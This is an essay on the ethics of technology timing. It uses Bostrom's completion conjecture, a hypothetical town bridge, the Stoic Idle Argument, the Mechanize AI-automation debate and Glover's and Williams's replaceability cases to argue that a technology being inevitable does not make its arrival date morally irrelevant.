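# If a technology is inevitable, does it matter morally when it arrives?

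## What it means to call a technology inevitable

People call a technology inevitable when they think somebody will develop it sooner or later, whatever any particular person, company or government decides. They often conclude that hurrying it along does no real good, delaying it does no real harm, and its arrival date has no moral weight. Ethics, economics and the history of technology all bear on whether this reasoning is sound, because it mixes the question of how much the date matters with questions about what determines it and who can change it.

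In its weakest sense, "inevitable" means *eventual arrival*: if research continues, someone will develop the technology at some date. A much stronger claim is that the technology has a *fixed date*, which no available action would change. The first claim allows for a century's delay because of a war, or because governments lose interest in funding the research, while the second allows for this only if those causes are themselves beyond anyone's control. Neither claim settles what form the technology will take, just as one can be sure that a town will find a dry way across its river without knowing whether the engineers will choose a bridge or a tunnel. In a passage that Drago quotes in *Technocalvinism*, the automation company Mechanize likewise lists what to invent, how to invent it and when as separate choices. From here on, "inevitable" on its own means eventual arrival.

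### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) stated a version of eventual arrival for technology as a whole, which he named the Technological Completion Conjecture. He conjectured that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

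Bostrom finds this plausible because neglect tends not to last. Suppose that funders ignore some capability for decades. Researchers working on other things may stumble on an indirect route to it, or instruments and general understanding may improve so much that the ignored route takes only a tiny effort. In a footnote, Bostrom compares research effort to sand poured into a large box, which represents all the capabilities that some possible technology could provide. How one pours the sand determines where the piles form and how fast they grow, but anyone who keeps pouring will eventually fill the box.

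The conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach with any amount of further effort. Or it might be well within reach but never arrive because nobody develops the only technology that provides it, even though other research continues. Someone could also accept the conjecture but deny its condition, that technological development continues. If humanity goes extinct next century, development will stop with some capabilities never reached, and the conjecture could still be true because it doesn't say that they would be reached in that case.

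The conjecture is also hard to test. Pointing to a capability that nobody has obtained does little to refute it, because the conjecture sets no deadline. Bostrom says that one might find the underlying idea plausible without thinking it strictly true, and he offers a milder version, in which continued development would eventually yield most of the important capabilities, though perhaps not all of them.

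Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks the strict version cannot be right. Intelligent life has finite time and resources, while the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be even fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He calls this objection uninteresting because the conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines. In his version, an advanced civilisation has every significant capability or could get a missing one if somebody needed or wanted it. This is a weaker claim than Bostrom's, because a civilisation that could develop some technology but never does would satisfy it and would be a counterexample to Bostrom's.

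Because the claim is about capabilities rather than particular machines, it also doesn't predict what form a technology will take. Sandberg points out that relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all do the switching inside a computer, so in principle a computer doesn't need any particular one of them. He reads the conjecture as denying that early accidents constrain technology permanently. The first design attracts investment and sets the standards for a while, but he suggests that over the whole of history such accidents stop limiting what people can do. They could still have a great effect for a century or two, which is long enough to cover the lifetimes of most people who care about the technology.

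### Date, order and use

The conjecture does not imply a fixed date. Bostrom allows that people might reach some capabilities sooner depending on where research money goes. He also allows that, if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might have happened at a very different time and place, or a slow trickle of invention might have replaced it. Individual machines can also be built long after they are conceived. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg adds that workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts accurately enough. If so, physics did not cause the delay. By 1991, electronic computers had been doing the calculating for decades, so the capability arrived well before the machine, in another form.

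The order in which technologies arrive is also open, and Bostrom says the results may depend on it, as well as on the receiving society's laws and customs, people's choices, and luck. A society that obtains a capability can also use it in different ways or not at all.

Bostrom did not take his own conjecture to imply fatalism. A decade later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper on technologies that could devastate civilisation, he wrote that even if humanity were bound to develop every technology it can, "it can still matter when they are developed". Whether he is right is a question of ethics as much as of history.

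### A bridge in five years or in fifteen

Suppose a town has a slow river ferry and its council will certainly build a bridge, but the bridge could open in five years or in fifteen. A thousand people cross the river every day, and the bridge would save each of them half an hour.

The *benefit flow* of a technology is the net good it does per year, compared with not having it. For the bridge, this is roughly 180,000 hours a year, less upkeep and whatever the ferry crew lose. Benefit flow can be negative, as it would be if the bridge brought lorries through the middle of town and the townspeople hated them.

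Suppose that one councillor campaigns for the bridge and it opens in year five. What she achieved depends on the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if she had not campaigned. The *shift* is the difference in time between the actual opening and the counterfactual one. If the bridge would otherwise have opened in year fifteen, the shift is ten years, and the town gained about 1.8 million hours. If her colleagues would have got it open by year six without her, the shift is one year and the gain is a tenth as large. In both cases the town would eventually have had a bridge without her, so her contribution was the extra time it had one.

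How large a ten-year delay looks depends on the *horizon*, the length of future over which one counts gains and losses. Over ten years, a bridge that opens in year five gives five years of service, and one that opens in year fifteen gives none. Over a hundred years the figures are 95 and 85, and over a thousand they are 995 and 985. As the horizon grows from a hundred years to a thousand, the delay falls from about a tenth of the total to about a hundredth, but people still spend the same number of hours waiting for the ferry.

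These sums assume that the bridge keeps serving the town until the end of the horizon. If it would instead stand for sixty years from its opening and nobody would replace it, a delay would change when the town gets its sixty years of use but not how many it gets, as long as the horizon is long enough to include them all.

### Whose good counts

Which sixty years the town gets may still matter, because different people live in different periods. On a *person-affecting view*, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, usually those already alive. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Derek Parfit's formula for the underlying intuition: "what is bad must be bad for someone". An old woman who takes the ferry today and will die in year ten will never use a bridge that opens in year fifteen, and on this view her loss is the kind that makes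 the delay bad.

On an *impersonal view*, the good of all possible future people counts, whoever they turn out to be. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, regardless of whether the same people exist in each.

The two views direct attention to different dangers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on when to launch an AI far beyond human ability, observes that the risk of individual death stands out on the person-affecting view, while existential risk becomes a central concern on the impersonal one. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.)

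Changing when a technology with wide effects arrives also changes who is born. Parfit asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had ever invented railways and motor cars. A child's identity depends on which egg and sperm meet, and a small change in the parents' movements can change that. Even a bridge changes who meets whom and when they get home. So it will usually be false that a child born in year forty would have been better off had the bridge opened earlier, since that child would probably not have existed. On the strictest person-affecting reading, delaying the bridge is bad for the people alive now and for very few others. An impersonal theorist can instead compare how well people live on each timetable, whoever they are.

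### Three ways to say that timing does not matter

Someone who says that the timing of the bridge does not matter could mean that the date makes no moral difference, that it makes only a trivial difference compared with other things, or that it makes a difference, perhaps a large one, that the person deciding cannot change. People switch between these claims without noticing, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

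The claim that the date makes *no difference* is a very strong claim about value. Defending it for the bridge would require showing that the ten years between the two dates contain no net gain or loss that counts, and that everything afterwards goes equally well on either timetable. The relevant evidence concerns the flow of benefits, who would miss out during the gap, and whether the technology would do more good or more harm if it arrived in the later society. Moral argument is also relevant, since a delay that harms nobody on one view may be a loss on another. Proof that the town is certain to build the bridge does not support the claim, because the ferry passengers lose their half hours during the delay even when the bridge is certain.

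Calling the difference *trivial* means that it is small relative to something else, so the claim requires numbers for both. The size of the difference is the shift multiplied by the benefit flow. Ten years of saved half hours might well look small if hurrying the work raised the chance that the bridge would fall down with people on it, but there would be no reason to ignore them if hurrying had no other effect. The comparison also depends on the horizon, for the reason already given, and on *pure time preference*, the practice of counting a good for less merely because it comes later. Bostrom separates this from the ordinary worry that one may not live to enjoy the good. Someone with a strong pure time preference gives little weight to the bridge's distant centuries, so the next fifteen years make up more of the total.

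Even a short shift in a technology's arrival date can matter. Bostrom gives the case of a dangerous technology that carries a significant risk every month until people have developed and deployed effective defences against it. A shift of a single month could be important there, depending on the size of the monthly risk and on whether the defences stay on their own schedule or shift with the technology.

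The claim that the person deciding *cannot change the date* is causal, and whether it is true depends on who that person is. A ferry passenger who writes to the newspaper may have no effect on the opening date, but the head of the council may be able to move it by years. Assessing the claim requires knowing who else would do the work if this person did not, how soon they would do it, and whether the project depends on some skill or permission that few people can supply. When several inventors reached the same thing independently, that suggests a replacement could have done the work soon, though perhaps still later than the original person. Bostrom remarks that people who say somebody else will develop the thing anyway tend to overlook that a given scientist or developer has at least some marginal effect on when it arrives.

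Several people can also do together what none of them can do alone. Imagine that six of the nine councillors vote to start the bridge now, when five votes are enough. None of the six could have postponed it by switching sides alone, but any two of them could have done so together. Each councillor in the majority can therefore truthfully say "I cannot change the date", but it does not follow that the majority cannot change it.

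If a technology had a fixed arrival date, nobody could change when it came, but the date could still matter. Nobody can change the hour at which a hurricane reaches the coast, and that hour matters a great deal to people who are still packing their cars. The claim that a technology will arrive eventually is weaker than the claim that it has a fixed date. It doesn't imply that nobody can change the date, or that the date makes little or no difference.

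The rest of this report assumes, for the sake of argument, that every technology it discusses will eventually arrive. This is a generous assumption, because the completion conjecture is so hard to test. The further claim that a technology will arrive on a fixed date needs a separate argument.

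## Why "it will happen anyway" does not settle the matter

Suppose, then, that the technology is coming. People who say "it will happen anyway" usually offer this as a reason to stop arguing about whether to hurry it along or hold it back. Written out in full, their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The technology will arrive at some date, whether or not anyone hastens or delays it.
2. Things will go equally well whatever that date is.
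3. If things will go equally well with an action and without it, the action has no moral weight.
4. So hastening or delaying the technology has no moral weight.

People tend to state the first line and leave out the second, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. An inevitable technology arrives in every future being compared, but those futures can still differ in when it arrives, what form it takes, and what happens to people in the meantime. Anyone who claims these differences don't matter has to argue for that separately. Many moral philosophers would also object to the third line, but their objection is strongest when the argument is about one person's part in the work, so it can wait.

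If a technology is sure to arrive, its timing is a larger part of what is at stake. Suppose the town might never build its bridge. Over a hundred years, the difference between a bridge in year five and no bridge is about 17.1 million hours, and a ten-year delay accounts for only 1.8 million of those, or about a tenth. Once everyone is sure that the town will build the bridge, the other 15.3 million hours are no longer at stake. The delay still means 1.8 million lost hours, but those are now all that is left to argue about, apart from what sort of bridge to build. Certainty also makes hastening the work more valuable, since speeding up a project that has an even chance of collapse is worth, on average, half as much as speeding up one that is sure to finish. So someone who is convinced that a technology is inevitable has, if anything, more reason than a doubter to care about when it arrives.

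A person might mean something more sensible by the remark. *'But it will happen anyway'*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, discusses two such meanings. The speaker may want to spend effort on limiting a technology's harms instead of on a hopeless campaign to stop it. Or the speaker may distrust today's objections because many innovations that once struck people as repugnant later came to seem innocent. The post treats the second reading as the best one, but adds that things don't stop being wrong just because many people accept them. Both readings give reasonable advice, but neither implies that the date is unimportant. The advice about limiting harms suggests that the date does matter, because people need time to prepare for a technology.

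### Every death is inevitable

Death is inevitable, but its date still matters morally, so inevitability alone can't make the timing of an event morally irrelevant. Suppose a man poisons his eighty-year-old aunt, who would otherwise have lived to ninety, and tells the court that she would have died anyway. That is true, and she would also have been dead in two hundred years whatever he did, but neither fact is a defence. The court should convict him. He took ten years of life from her, which is a large part of what made the killing wrong.

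Medicine is similar. Doctors can only postpone death, but people still think hospitals are worth the money.

Killing is wrong for reasons besides the time it takes from the victim. If the nephew had poisoned his aunt an hour before a stroke would have killed her, she would have lost only an hour of life, but he would still have done something terrible. One possible explanation is that he would have violated her right to decide what happened to her. That explanation doesn't make inevitability an excuse, because it implies that killing can be seriously wrong even when the victim would have died at almost the same time anyway.

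The comparison with death shows that "it will happen anyway" doesn't imply "it doesn't matter when", but it doesn't show that the date of any particular technology matters. An earlier death usually means less of a good thing, whereas a technology brings benefits or harms, which determine whether a delay is bad and how bad it is. The nephew also did something to his aunt, while people who die waiting for a late vaccine mostly die because nobody helped them in time, which many people regard as a different and lesser kind of wrong. Still, if the vaccine comes later, some people die earlier than they otherwise would, so anyone who thinks the dates of those deaths matter has to think the date of the vaccine matters too.

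### The Idle Argument

"It will happen anyway" closely resembles what ancient philosophers called the Idle Argument, or the Lazy Argument. Cicero sets out the argument in *On Fate*, and Lexitechnia's *The Lazy Argument* gives the passage in Latin and English. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call a doctor. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

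The mistake is in the words "whether or not". The fact that a patient will recover doesn't mean he would have recovered whatever he did. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, so he had good reason to answer the argument. In Cicero's account, which The Logic Museum prints with a translation, he distinguished simple facts from joined ones. If Socrates is fated to die on a particular day, that is a simple fact, because he will die then whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because that act is fated too. Likewise, a patient may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover. The classicist Peter Jones explains the Stoic idea as conditional fate: if I go to the doctor, I shall recover.

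Technologies arrive only if people develop them. A prediction that a town will build a bridge is a prediction that people will draw up plans, raise money and pour concrete, so it does not imply that the bridge will appear without their work. Bostrom allowed for this when he made continued research a condition of his completion conjecture.

Chrysippus' reply doesn't address whether a person is replaceable, though. No one else could have taken Laius' place, but several people could usually take an engineer's. An engineer can accept that the bridge needs engineers and still think that the council could easily replace him.

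The Idle Argument also covers only whether a patient recovers, not how long recovery takes. A patient who is certain to get well with or without a doctor may still prefer a week in bed to three months, and so has good reason to call one. Effort would be pointless only if the timing were fated too, as in Chrysippus' example of Socrates, who is fated to die on a particular day. Similarly, effort would be pointless for an inevitable technology only if its arrival date were fixed.

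### When the date really is indifferent

Sometimes the missing premise is true, and things do go equally well whatever the date. This is often because something else is causing the delay. Suppose the approach road to the bridge has to cross a field, and the farmer who owns it is fighting the council in court, so nobody will be able to use the bridge before year fifteen. Finishing the bridge in year five then saves nobody any time, and it leaves the council with ten years of upkeep on an idle bridge. The date of the road now matters instead, and a councillor who cares about the ferry passengers should talk to the farmer. She should also check that finishing the bridge early wouldn't bring the road forward, since an unused bridge would embarrass the council and might encourage it to settle.

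Gains and losses can also cancel out. If the bridge lasts sixty years and is never replaced, someone who counts every person's hours equally, whenever they live, has no reason to prefer an early opening to a late one, though people who use the ferry now may. But people sometimes claim that gains and losses balance exactly when they only mean that they can't tell which are larger. A council that doesn't know whether an early bridge would do more good than harm doesn't know that the two are equal, and it may have a lot to gain from finding out.

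The most general case of indifference comes from a way of ranking infinite futures. Suppose that a technology makes the world better by an amount *b* every year after it arrives in year *T*, and rank outcomes by their average welfare. Over the first *N* years, the technology's average yearly contribution is

*b* × (*N* − *T*) / *N* = *b* × (1 − *T*/*N*).

As *N* grows without limit, *T*/*N* shrinks towards zero, and the average approaches *b* whether the technology arrives in year five, year fifteen or year five million. No finite delay therefore makes a difference on this ranking.

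The mathematics is right, but it applies to more than technology. Ranking outcomes by average welfare over an infinite future also implies that a century-long famine makes no difference if it leaves no permanent trace. Most people will take this as a reason to doubt that the average is all that counts. Comparing running totals gives a different answer. The town with the early bridge is 1.8 million hours ahead after twenty years, and it is still 1.8 million hours ahead after a million years, provided that the bridge keeps serving the town. Even someone who accepts the average has to care about the date if a hasty arrival could do permanent damage, because a permanent loss lowers the average.

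### "The future of AI is already written"

Some people who believe a technology is inevitable also want to build it quickly. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for their automation company Mechanize, that AI systems able to replace human workers entirely will be created whatever anyone chooses. They end by inviting software engineers to help speed up the process.

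They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and say that any barriers people put in its way "will only delay the inevitable". Their economic argument is that a tool that only assists a worker is always limited by the worker. Someone with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room she is in, while a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. So they think full replacement will outcompete such tools in the long run.

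Barnett and colleagues also appeal to history, citing cases of simultaneous invention and failed bans. In the early nineteenth century Britain prohibited the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years. They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take many decades to give anyone much of an advantage. These examples are evidence against permanent prevention, but they provide little evidence about whether delay is possible, which Barnett and colleagues explicitly allow it may be.

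The three never quite claim that the date is fixed. Their opening list of choices includes when to invent something, but when they say what is beyond human choice, they mention only "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way". They have to leave out timing, because asking engineers to accelerate a technology would be pointless if nobody could change its date.

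Barnett and colleagues also need the date to matter. They say full automation will bring enormous material abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today, and that it might end chronic pain. The benefit to people alive today is a reason for speed in particular, because a cure can't help someone who has already died. They therefore reject the premise that things go equally well at every date, which anyone would need to argue from inevitability to indifference about timing.

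One can consistently believe that a technology is inevitable, that its date can be changed and that sooner is better. But inevitability then does very little to support the call for speed. It rules out never having the technology, so someone who objects to full automation as such has to argue against having it soon instead. Arguments from its benefits have to change in the same way. Barnett and colleagues say that the upside of automating all jobs will probably far exceed the costs, and they conclude that acceleration is desirable. If automation is inevitable, however, most of that upside and most of those costs will come whether or not it is accelerated. The case for acceleration therefore depends on the difference between an earlier and a later date. A technology can be well worth having and still be better ten years later, for instance if people need that time to work out how they will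 live without wages. The essay considers delay only as a way to keep human labour relevant for longer.

Their evidence also implies a limit on what their recruits could achieve. To show that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites, they estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4, a large language model, became available around 2020, about two years before the model was trained in 2022. If that gap is typical, a company that rushes can gain at most about two years, unless it can also bring the prerequisites forward.

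Drago calls this outlook "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whom he will save and whom he will damn. Calvin still preached constantly, and Marx, who thought the laws of history made the workers' revolution inevitable, wrote a pamphlet urging people to start it. Drago suggests that people who really believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't bother to promote it. As an argument, this is the Idle Argument again, now aimed at the believer. Marx could borrow Chrysippus' answer and say that perhaps the pamphlet was part of how the revolution would come about. Barnett and colleagues have an even easier answer, because they are recruiting people to change when the technology arrives.

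Drago does better when he asks why a company would want engineers to think the outcome is settled. He says very few people can advance the frontier of AI, and mentions a Meta offer to one researcher that reportedly reached $1.5 billion. If such people are that scarce, their refusals could delay the technology, and it would be wrong to tell them that refusing is pointless. Drago also complains that technocalvinists use inevitability to escape blame, and likens "the incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders". Barnett and colleagues don't ask to be excused, since they think full automation will be good. The excuse is more useful to an engineer who fears full automation but wants the job.

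Much of the disagreement is about whether the benefit flow is positive. Drago quotes an estimate Barnett published earlier in 2025 of a two in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within a hundred years. He asks how people without adequate wages would pay for life-extending treatments. Mechanize argues, in another post Drago quotes, that rich societies already redistribute income on a huge scale and that the wealth from automation will spread widely. Drago doubts that governments will keep investing in people whose work they no longer need. If he is right, concern for people now alive could be a reason to delay.

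### "If I don't, someone else will"

A scientist offered work on chemical weapons might agree that it would be better if nobody did this research, but add, truthfully, that somebody else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover (2003) begins with this scientist in *„Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej”*, the Polish version of his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He remarks that somebody is always willing to be a hired killer too, and most of us wouldn't take the excuse very seriously from a killer. But he thinks the excuse is hard to answer, especially for people who judge decisions mainly by their consequences, a view he defends.

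Glover distinguishes between an act that makes a tiny difference and one that makes none. An election has what he calls an absolute threshold. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, so a vote that doesn't carry a candidate across the threshold has no effect on the result. By contrast, using an electric heater during a power shortage might lengthen the power cut by a hundredth of a second for the whole community. Nobody would notice that, but every extra heater lengthens the cut a little more. According to Glover's *principle of divisibility*, each person in such a case does a fraction of the noticeable harm, and it is a mistake to treat that fraction as zero.

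He supports the principle with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty about doing the same again, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls, which hold a hundred beans each. The villagers lose their whole lunch again, although no single bandit has harmed any of them noticeably.

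Contributions to a technology's arrival date often add up gradually, as in the power cut, rather than mattering only if they cross a threshold, as in the election. If a hundred researchers each bring a weapon forward by three days, nobody may notice any one researcher's effect, but together they bring it forward by almost ten months. On Glover's principle, each is responsible for a hundredth of the harm the weapon does in those months.

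This doesn't yet deal with the weapons scientist, because he has a replacement. If the replacement is equally good and starts at the same time, his refusal doesn't change the date. But such replacements are rare. The laboratory has to find a second candidate, who may know less, work more slowly or leave another post empty, so his refusal may still cause some delay, although the replacement could also be faster.

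Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover argues that asking the scientist "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much. Fully described, his act is taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise have taken. If everyone in that position did the same, the results would be no worse than if they all refused.

Glover puts more trust in side effects. The scientist could do something more useful with his time, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some effects also reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. In a run on a currency, each person who stops buying it lowers everyone else's confidence in it. Refusals by scientists might spread similarly, until a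 laboratory that could easily replace one person struggles to replace twenty. But Glover says of spirals in general that nobody can tell in advance where one will begin or how fast it will grow.

He admits that side effects won't always favour refusal. If the scientist is obscure, has a large family to feed and has little chance of finding other work, a consequentialist may have to conclude that he should take the job.

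### A chemist who would slow the work down

The best-known case of this kind comes from Bernard Williams's half of Smart and Williams, *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). In the version in University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, George has just finished a chemistry doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and is bad for their small children. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but the older man replies that if George refuses, the laboratory will still be there, and the job will certainly go to one of George's contemporaries who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

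George's choice is usually discussed as a question of integrity, but it also affects timing. The laboratory will do its research whether or not he joins, but the work will go more slowly if he does. Suppose the zealous chemist would produce a new weapon in eight years and George would take ten. If the weapon does harm for as long as it exists, George can spare the world two years of that harm and feed his children by taking the job. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”* recounts that Williams thought utilitarians would tell George to accept. On these figures, their advice depends on the weapon's arrival date making a difference.

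The plan might not work. George could get interested in the chemistry, or the laboratory could fire him for being slow and hire the other man. Glover's own scientist similarly plans to do as little work as he can without losing his job. Glover warns that someone who lives by deceit at work may have trouble keeping it out of the rest of his life, and may become so disgusted with himself that he stops trying to act morally.

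Williams has a deeper complaint about how utilitarians reach their answer, which Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) divides into two parts. The first is that utilitarians hold people responsible for too much, including what other people do, so George has to answer for the zealous chemist's research as well as his own. The second is that nobody can reason like this and keep his integrity. George's opposition to chemical warfare is part of who he is, and the utilitarian asks him to set it aside because of what somebody else would do.

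Glover discusses a similar thought, which he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle after a line Solzhenitsyn quoted in his Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world, but not through me. Glover thinks that people who live by this keep their own hands clean, but that others will probably suffer for it. He recalls the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire by an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When the other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover can still admire a man who can't bring himself to do something terrible. But he denies that this makes the refusal right, since people often admire someone's character while thinking he made the wrong decision.

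For a consequentialist like Glover, a person who hastens or slows a technology is responsible for the effects of the change in timing, plus any side effects. This limits her blame just as it limited the councillor's credit for the bridge. If a weapons scientist's replacement would have taken a month longer, the scientist is responsible for the effects of the weapon arriving a month earlier, which may include a great deal of harm.

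Some writers on careers have relied heavily on this kind of reasoning. A person's *replaceability* is the extent to which someone else would do what she declines to do. The EA Forum repeats an example from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation: a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations saves fewer than a hundred extra lives, because another surgeon would probably have taken her job. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, argued that an ethically minded person can choose a career by its consequences alone, once they are adjusted for replaceability. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, used replaceability in defending lucrative but morally controversial careers whose earnings go to charity, and considered objections based on harm and integrity.

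80,000 Hours had taught that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it said that people had been misusing the idea and giving it too much weight, and that it might have been better not to draw attention to it. Forty years earlier, Glover had considered a similar worry, that subtle consequentialist reasoning would do damage if it became popular, because most people don't reason subtly and tend to favour themselves. He replied that people aren't as dim as the critics suppose, and that a consequentialist can keep some of his morality to himself.

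Many non-consequentialists would reject the argument's third line, that an action has no moral weight if things go equally well without it. They think a person can do wrong by taking part in something that would have happened identically without him. On this view, the weapons scientist has no excuse even if his replacement would do the job equally well and finish on the same date. Taking part may also be unfair. If other chemists have given up good salaries to keep a weapons programme short of staff, one who takes the money is exploiting their sacrifice. Glover is unimpressed by complaints about fairness when nobody has to work harder as a result, but Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) objects that people who care about fairness think unfairness is bad whether or not it burdens anyone.

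Non-consequentialists also often distinguish between doing harm and failing to prevent it, though Glover is sceptical of this distinction. It means that two people can change the arrival date by the same amount and deserve very different amounts of blame. An engineer who brings a weapon forward by a year has helped to harm its victims. Another, who could have delayed it by a year from inside the project but became a schoolteacher instead, has merely failed to protect them. Similarly, someone who sabotages vaccine research harms the people who die waiting for the vaccine, while someone who never joined the project usually doesn't. Most non-consequentialists still give consequences some weight, so they too have reason to care about the date, but it won't always decide the matter for them. They can think George is right to refuse the job even though his refusal means the weapon will arrive two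 years sooner.

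## What an earlier date is worth

Anyone who gives consequences some weight needs a way to value a two-year shift. For the bridge, we could multiply the length of the shift by the benefit per year, because the whole town could use the bridge from the day it opened.

### The area between two curves

People rarely take up a technology all at once. Factories have to make it, and users have to hear about it, afford it and decide to trust it. An *adoption curve* plots how widely people use a technology over time. If the curve has the same shape whatever the arrival date, an earlier arrival slides the whole curve to the left, and the gain is the area between the two curves multiplied by the benefit flow at full use.

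Let *A* be the share of full use that the technology has reached, and let *b* be its benefit flow at full use. If it arrives in year *T*, the good it does by year *H* is *b* times the area under the adoption curve over the first *H* − *T* years of use. If it arrives *d* years sooner, the curve runs for *d* more years before *H*. The two totals share everything up to that point, so the difference is

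gain = *b* × (area under *A* from *H* − *T* to *H* − *T* + *d*).

If the technology has reached full use by then, *A* equals 1 over the whole of that stretch, and

gain = *b* × *d*.

The length of the rollout doesn't affect the difference between the two versions, because both go through the same rollout and the earlier one then has *d* extra years of full use.

A hypothetical vaccine prevents 400,000 deaths a year once everyone who needs it has it. It could arrive at the start of year 1 or year 3, and in either case its use grows steadily for four years to reach that level.

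| Year | Deaths prevented, early vaccine | Deaths prevented, late vaccine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 150,000 | 0 | 150,000 |
| 3 | 250,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 350,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 400,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| 6 | 400,000 | 350,000 | 50,000 |
| Each later year | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 |

The differences add up to 800,000 deaths, which is two years times 400,000. Only 200,000 of them fall in years 1 and 2, before the late vaccine exists. The other 600,000 fall in the next four years, when doctors have a vaccine on either timetable but more people have received the early one. If the rollout took twenty years instead of four, the gain would still be 800,000, but only 40,000 of those deaths would fall in the first two years. Counting only the deaths before the late vaccine arrived would then miss nearly all of the gain.

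### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the disease would go on killing at the same rate. If better sanitation wiped it out at the end of year 3, the early vaccine would prevent only 400,000 deaths, the total from the first three rows of the table. If the death rate is rising, an earlier date is worth more. In an epidemic, a few weeks can be worth a great deal if they fall just before the peak.

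The technology must also reach full use within the horizon. Someone who looks only three years ahead also gets 400,000, even if the disease never goes away, because the rest of the gain comes later.

The assumption that both versions follow the same curve is easy to overlook. Suppose the early vaccine arrives two years sooner, but before the factories are ready, so its rollout takes eight years instead of four. A steady rollout loses the equivalent of half its length in full use, which is four years for the early vaccine and two for the later one. That difference cancels the whole gain from arriving sooner.

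Finally, the formula applies only if people would stop using the technology on the same date whenever they started, perhaps because something better replaces it. The bridge that lasts sixty years and has no successor fails this condition, since building it earlier also means losing it earlier. The benefit flow is net, so any harm that a delay would have avoided is subtracted from the gain.

### Pure time preference

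An earlier benefit can be better than a later one even if we aren't impatient. The early vaccine prevents 800,000 more deaths, and someone who cares exactly as much about a death in year 90 as about one in year 1 still has to count those deaths. For the sixty-year bridge, though, impatience is roughly the only reason to prefer an earlier date, at least for someone who doesn't mind whose time it saves.

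Adding pure time preference reduces the gain. If a death counts for 3 per cent less with each year it lies in the future, the 800,000 deaths in the table count as about 733,000, because most of them are a few years away.

It also makes the gain look larger as a share of the whole, since the distant future counts for less. At 3 per cent, the early vaccine's benefits over an endless future add up to only about 12.8 million deaths prevented. If that total is *V* and the discount rate is *r*, a delay of *d* years costs

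*V* × (1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*d*),

which for two years is just under 6 per cent of the total. A person can therefore discount the future, count fewer lives lost to the delay, and still think the delay more serious compared with everything the vaccine will ever do.

Economists also discount the future for reasons other than impatience. Money can earn interest, for example, and future people may be richer. Neither reason shows that a child's death matters less because it happens later.

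### Credit for the years gained

The hypothetical vaccine prevents 20 million deaths in its first fifty years of full use. If somebody else would have discovered it two years later, the scientist who discovered it prevented 800,000 of those deaths, or 4 per cent. That is far fewer than the 20 million she might be credited with, but it is still a huge amount of good for one person to have done.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes that a discovery "moves the arrival of information from a later point in time" to an earlier one. Its value is therefore the value of having the information sooner, which may be far less than the value of the information itself. He begins with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. He finds this harsh but thinks it hints at a truth. The first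 person to solve a famous problem may have shown great skill, but if others would soon have solved it, the world has probably not gained much. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014).

Bostrom thinks having a solution even slightly sooner can be immensely valuable if people use it immediately, or if it makes possible further work that is itself important and urgent.

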